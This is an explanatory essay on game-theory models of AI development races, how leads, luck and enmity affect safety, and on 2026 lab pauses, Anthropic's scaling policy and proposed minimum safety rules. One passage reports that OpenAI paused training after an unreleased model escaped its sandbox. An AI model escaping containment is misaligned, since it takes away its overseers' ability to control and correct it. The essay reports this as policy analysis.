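A lab benefits from a lead only if the lead lasts. In ideal open source, where every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead. Each lab also bears the full danger that its research adds, because its work moves every lab forward. The labs then slow down to the pace of the common rule, which takes 69 months and has a 6% risk. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep their lead until then. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

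### Short races and long ones

Han and co-authors' *To regulate or not* models a race of many rounds. Careless teams move b times as fast as careful ones, and the first team to finish wins the prize. The length of the race varies, but decisiveness can't, because speed decides the winner with certainty.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than what the teams earn along the way. Let p be the chance that a careless team loses everything, and let b be how many times as fast carelessness makes a team. Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if p is above 1 − 1/b. But a careless team always beats a careful one, so if teams copy whoever does best, carelessness tends to spread unless p is above 1 − 1/(3b). If b is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78% (calculation made for this reference). When p is between the two thresholds, the teams tend to end up careless although they would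 all prefer to be careful.

In a long race, the prize is spread over so many rounds that the profits from each round matter more. A careless team also has more rounds in which it might be caught. Safety then depends more on those profits and the chance of being caught, and less on the wish to finish first.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which a laggard can catch up. Two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology, and each has a fixed chance of advancing at every step. At each step a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The state that uses the more powerful version gets the first chance to win. If it neither wins nor causes a disaster, its rival gets a chance too.

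Enmity means the same as in the 2013 model. The draft has no single parameter for decisiveness, but it varies how well the less advanced technology works, which determines whether a laggard has a realistic chance.

Suppose the leader uses a version that it understands. Each of its attempts has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. The laggard can build something just as powerful but doesn't understand it well, so each of its attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. Suppose also that progress is too slow to matter. All calculations in this example were made for this reference.

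If the laggard stays out, the leader eventually wins or causes a disaster, and the risk is 1/14, or 7%. If the laggard joins in, each state has an equal chance of being the one that ends the race, and the risk rises to 43%. The laggard gambles if

enmity × 13% > 11% − 1%,

so it gambles when enmity is above about 0.77. The left side is what it loses when the leader wins, and the right side is the extra danger of its own attempts. If the laggard catches up, it can use the technology as safely as the leader, and the risk goes back to 7%.

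Stafford and colleagues prove a more general version of this pattern under certain conditions. If enmity and the performance of the less advanced technology are both high, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If either is somewhat lower, the laggard waits and a tie is more dangerous. If either is low enough, neither state takes any risk until one has fully mastered the technology.

Another reason for caution about the original finding is that a wider gap between teams reduces the risk only if it discourages the laggard. A laggard with no realistic chance gives up, but one with a small chance and a strong fear of losing becomes the main source of danger. For much the same reason, a wider gap also raises the risk in the one-shot race when luck plays a moderate part.

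Making the technology safer can also make the race more dangerous. In one of the draft's examples, where enmity is 0.3, states always use their most powerful version if each use has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on using only the weaker version, and only when they are level. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore lead states that had been avoiding the most powerful version to use it, and the risk over the whole race would rise.

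### A disaster that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks only at when to deploy. The first of two players to deploy AGI is certain to be the leader, so no luck enters the contest. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of a disaster to each player and π the chance that the AGI is safe. The follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

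leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The cost of disaster is the same in both, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The value at which deployment is worthwhile in itself is higher and does depend on D:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

For example, suppose that deployment costs 1, a disaster costs 100, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. Deployment is worthwhile only if V is above 26.25, but a player that fears its rival will deploy would itself deploy at any V above 1.25 (calculations made for this reference). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A larger disaster cost D widens it by raising the upper threshold while leaving the lower one unchanged.

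The follower's share of the prize is the closest equivalent to decisiveness in this model. If it rises to 40%, the first threshold rises from 1.25 to 6.25, and as it approaches a half, teams lose their reason to deploy first. Tan therefore suggests sharing the prize, as a windfall clause would.

The cancellation depends on the danger being the same whoever deploys. In the 2013 model, a team that fears disaster can choose a higher safety level, so the cost of disaster affects its choice. Tan's players choose only between deploying and letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would have more time for safety research, and the cost of disaster would matter again.

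If each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, D doesn't cancel. It makes the problem worse, because it gives each player an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with D. In the example, a player that thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 79% chance would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, just to keep the rival from deploying (calculation made for this reference).

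### How long a lead lasts

The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line. The two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Since neither firm ever wins, there is no decisiveness to vary, and a lead is worth the extra profit it brings while it lasts.

Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, so the safe pace is g. Let a be the rate at which racing at top speed raises a firm's own profits, and k the rate at which it lowers the rival's. If the danger rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, two thresholds separate the three regions described earlier. Only racing is stable when the danger rate is below (1 − g)(a − k), and only the safe pace is stable when it is above (1 − g)a.

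The first threshold is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of keeping to the safe pace. The second is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. The second is higher because the leader gets no benefit from a matching slowdown by its rival.

One of the paper's examples has a = 2, k = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. If a unit of time is ten years, racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The danger thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year.

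If one firm is ahead, the safe outcome requires it to keep to the safe pace while the other races to catch up. After that, both keep to the safe pace. Both firms have the same top speed, so the follower can catch up only if the leader chooses not to race.

The table shows the largest lead, in years of work at top speed, that a leader starting level with safety research would give up (calculated for this reference). The last column is explained below.

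| Danger per year | Largest lead the leader gives up | Longest delay in detecting a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 6% | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any | any |

When the danger is 9% a year, a leader that is two years ahead waits, and the firms can stay safe from then on. A leader that is four years ahead keeps racing permanently, with a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. A wider gap is therefore more dangerous in this model, whereas in the 2013 model it lets the leader be more careful.

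The difference arises because a team in the 2013 model only has to be in front at the finish, so it can trade the rest of its lead for safety without losing anything. In this model, a larger lead earns more money, and waiting shrinks the lead. The 2013 model is closer to a race with a clear finish and a lasting prize, and this one is closer to competition between firms that sell one AI model after another.

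The leader also has to believe that the follower will slow down after catching up. In the paper's version of the example, where the danger grows as capability moves further ahead, a leader with a small lead gets 0.345 per unit of its current profits by racing at once. Slowing down gets it 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, or 0.370 (calculated for this reference) if the rival slows down too.

### Hidden leads

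Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that can see each other's models only after a delay, when the models go on sale. A firm that abandons the safe pace can race in secret during the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

The last column of the earlier table gives the longest delay in detecting cheating at which neither firm gains by it, if both race forever after detection. The firms have to detect cheating within about 11 months if the danger is 6% a year, and within about six years if it is 9%. Racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay.

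In this race, seeing a rival's capabilities helps the firms stay safe, while in the 2013 model it usually makes teams skimp more on safety. The 2013 teams choose once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to the safe pace, and respond if it isn't.

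## Which of these cases does AI development resemble?

We can't yet say whether AI development is closer to the model's safe races or its dangerous ones. In the model, that depends on how the gap between developers compares with the time they could gain by skimping on safety. The leading developers seem to be close together, but nobody has measured how much time they could gain.

Armstrong and colleagues advise favouring research paths where skimping on precautions gains little. This could mean choosing paths with quick precautions, such as safety tests that developers can run during training instead of afterwards. It could also mean choosing systems that won't work without the precautions, so a team that skips them doesn't finish any sooner.

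### The historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe four historical races that illustrate how rivals react to a gap between them. They rate the laggard's risk-taking as high in the missile and space races, and as low in South Africa's nuclear programme and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases don't test the model, because there is only one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and the risk ratings are judgments.

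In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal in the hope that the United States would give up, which is much the same logic as the model's. Instead, the United States built over 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to private information, but the Americans may have believed they were far behind and raced anyway because enmity was so high. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for why North Korea sought nuclear weapons despite being far behind.

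South Africa is a doubtful example of a small gap. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, its rivals didn't race because they didn't know how far behind they were, which suggests the gap was large.

The four months between Sputnik and the first American satellite give a rough size for one gap. But there is no estimate of how much time either side could have saved by skimping on precautions, so it isn't clear whether four months was a large lead or a small one. Without that estimate, we can't use this gap to test the finding about µ.

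Decisiveness is just as hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an indirect sign, since states that expect rapid progress probably believe m is high. By that standard, AI developers believe it is high. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "everything is happening faster". But rapid progress doesn't make a lead reliable, because the lead can keep changing hands.

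Secrecy is an equally ambiguous sign. American physicists began to hide their results around 1940, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as part of the turn from safety to speed. Anthropic is also becoming more secretive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it plans to move more of its research into restricted computing clusters. Anthropic counts this as a precaution because it makes its algorithmic secrets harder to steal.

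### A lead in weeks

For AI, the gap can be measured in time. Let L be the number of weeks by which a developer would beat its closest rival if both were equally careful, and let F be the number of weeks that full precautions would add. Then

Δ = L/F.

The leader's safety level in the original race, Δ/e, becomes L/(eF).

Amodei gives a rough idea of L in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These figures are upper limits, and he had a reason to stress how close the race is because he was explaining why a six-week delay is a large sacrifice.

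No comparable figure exists for F. The table shows why F matters, using a lead of 12 weeks, an enmity of 1 and public information. In the column with luck, a developer 12 weeks ahead of an equally careful rival is assumed to win three times out of four. All the figures were calculated for this reference.

| Weeks that full precautions cost (F) | Gap (Δ) | Decisiveness (m) | Risk with luck | Risk without luck |
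|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0% | 8% |
| 26 | 0.46 | 2.4 | 12% | 54% |
| 52 | 0.23 | 4.8 | 55% | 77% |
| 104 | 0.12 | 9.5 | 78% | 88% |

The lead is the same in every row, and so is the leader's chance of keeping it, but the risk with luck ranges from zero to 78%. A record of how often leading developers stay ahead would not be enough to estimate the risk, because it would give the product mΔ, which is the same in every row.

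The amount of luck matters about as much as F. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes a decisiveness of 0.075 per month, which is not a measured value. At that level, a 12-week lead wins only about 55% of the time. With that much luck, the risk would be zero in all four rows (calculated for this reference).

A lead over Chinese developers would allow more safety precautions. If the lead were 39 weeks, the middle of Amodei's range, and luck played no part, the leader could take full precautions that delayed it by up to 39 weeks, whatever its enmity. If full precautions delayed it by 52 weeks, the risk of disaster would be 25% at an enmity of 1 (calculation made for this reference).

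### Why the visible lead can mislead

L is the lead that a developer would have if its rival were equally careful, but outsiders see only the lead that remains after each side has chosen its precautions:

visible lead = L − F × (leader's safety level − rival's safety level).

Suppose that full precautions take 26 weeks and two developers release equally strong models at the same time. If both have a safety level of 0.4, L is zero. If one has a safety level of 0.9 and the other 0.4, L is 13 weeks (calculation made for this reference). In the original model, a leader that isn't yet fully safe spends its whole lead on precautions, so the two teams always finish at the same time. The model therefore predicts a close race on public tests both when the developers are equally capable and when a careful leader has a careless rival.

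The progress lost by delaying a week is also growing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year before.

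If a developer's advantage in capability stays the same while progress doubles in speed, its lead in weeks halves. If precautions still take as long as before, Δ halves too and the race becomes more dangerous. But AI may also make precautions faster, and then Δ might not change. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is using Claude to help write replacements for outside software. This suggests that some precautions are getting faster, but it doesn't show whether they are keeping up with research.

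### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work for safety reasons in 2026. These pauses are the closest thing we have to a measurement of F.

| Period in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | 4 months |
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | 2 weeks |
| From September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most advanced models | Unclear |
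| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Open-ended |

The first entry comes from a critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding Mythos back had probably meant losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026), the pause was two weeks long and applied to training aimed at deployment.

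OpenAI's September pause followed more security breaches, and around the start of December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks, and Amodei says the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause in general release.

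If a pause of w weeks raises a developer's safety level by some amount, then

F = w / (rise in safety level).

If Anthropic's six-week pause raised its safety level by 0.5, full precautions would take 12 weeks; if it raised the level by 0.1, they would take 60 weeks. With a 12-week lead, Δ would be 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second (calculated for this reference). Neither company has published an estimate of how much safer a pause made its models, so the length of the pause alone doesn't show whether the race is fairly safe or very dangerous.

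A developer that moves its best researchers to safety also slows down, even if it never stops training, and the number of weeks leaves this out. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

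However, a delay to one stage may set a company back by less than its full length, because other work can continue. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A company can also keep using a model for its own research while it holds back the release, so it may lose revenue without falling behind in the race.

How far a pause sets a developer back also depends on what its rivals do. If two developers each lose six weeks, the gap between them doesn't change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman said that their September pause had a real competitive downside, and that they had to decide without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. The 2013 model doesn't include this uncertainty. Its teams may not know each other's capabilities,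 but they correctly predict how careful a rival of any given capability will be.

Outsiders can't easily check the pauses either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. But it accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic also described one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

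Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but Tech Trenches reports that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise doesn't settle the question of cost.

### A leader that spends its lead

One of Anthropic's commitments is similar to how the leader in the original model uses its lead to be safer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, applies this commitment when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

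A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

The policy differs from the model in how much of the lead the leader spends. In the original race, a leader that isn't fully safe ends up with a safety level exactly Δ above its rival's. A leader that follows Anthropic's rule keeps part of its lead, so its safety level is

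rival's safety level + Δ − the part of Δ that it keeps.

If full precautions take 26 weeks, for example, a developer with a 12-week lead could be 0.46 safer than its rival, or only 0.31 safer if it wanted to keep four weeks of that lead (calculation made for this reference). Anthropic doesn't say how many weeks make a lead significant. The wording is the same in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July.

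Keeping some of the lead makes sense if luck plays a part. A leader in the logistic race also keeps some of its lead, because a rival that is almost level has a good chance of winning.

The commitment also requires good information. Anthropic says it will often not know enough to tell whether the conditions apply and will have to use its judgment. In the 2013 model with private information, a very capable team takes more precautions even though it knows nothing about its rival, because it will probably win. Anthropic's policy does not oblige a developer to delay if it is probably ahead but lacks clear evidence of it.

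If rivals are close, Anthropic promises to delay only if they have all shown strong safety measures, and then only to match them. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

This is a good description of the race without luck. As in the models where states race or pause, the argument for continuing to race is weaker if luck affects who wins, because a developer that pauses alone may still win.

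*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives another of the company's reasons for the change. The earlier policy required expensive precautions or even a pause when models crossed certain thresholds, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

The new commitment creates a similar problem, because a company that doesn't want to delay has a reason to conclude that its lead isn't significant. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of the competition if it thinks that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust have to approve the risk report.

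So far, Anthropic's behaviour doesn't follow the commitment closely. Rivals were only a few months behind, so it would have been hard to find clear evidence that none would soon catch up, and the policy probably didn't require the November delay. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the commitments don't cover. The delay therefore doesn't show whether the company would keep its promise to delay when it has a large lead.

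### Can policy change µ?

Policy can change µ more than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. A law can limit how much a team gains by skimping on safety, even though it can't easily change differences in talent or computing power.

Suppose the law sets a minimum safety level for every team. If each team knows the gap and there is no luck, the leader's safety level becomes

the larger of Δ/e and (minimum + Δ), up to 1

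This derivation was made for this reference. The second part is there because the runner-up can't go below the minimum, so the leader can exceed that minimum by the whole gap and still win.

For teams A and B, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the results are as follows (calculated for this reference).

| Minimum safety level | A's safety level | B's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
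| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

The minimum safety level has no effect until it exceeds the runner-up's safety level. It then makes the leader safer too, even though the leader already met it. If enmity is 1, the runner-up would otherwise take no precautions, so even a low minimum helps. With no information, all teams are equally careful, and a minimum helps only if it is higher than the level they would all choose anyway.

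Amodei proposes several rules of this kind, including mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations, according to the Associated Press. He also wants a ban on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but Webtekno notes that they don't propose a way to enforce this.

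A rule with thresholds needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests, and has published its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some gains, such as those from reasoning step by step. In the 2013 model, publishing capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, but a minimum safety level would limit how much safety the teams could give up in response.

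Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

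Skimping on safety saves time, but it may also give a company less of an advantage if careful companies attract better staff. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when recruits told them so. This is an executive's account of his own company, but if he is right, the effect raises µ without any law. He acknowledges that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In the original model, by contrast, a leader's capability does not make its rivals faster.

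National rules wouldn't bind foreign rivals. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic wants Congress to make every leading American lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. If each wait delayed the labs by its full length, a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers would cover two to six waits (calculated for this reference). The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working without the newest model.

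Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but he opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if it is judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further itself. On that view, a developer that is behind may be much less able to overtake than its lag in months suggests, and the American leaders can take more precautions.
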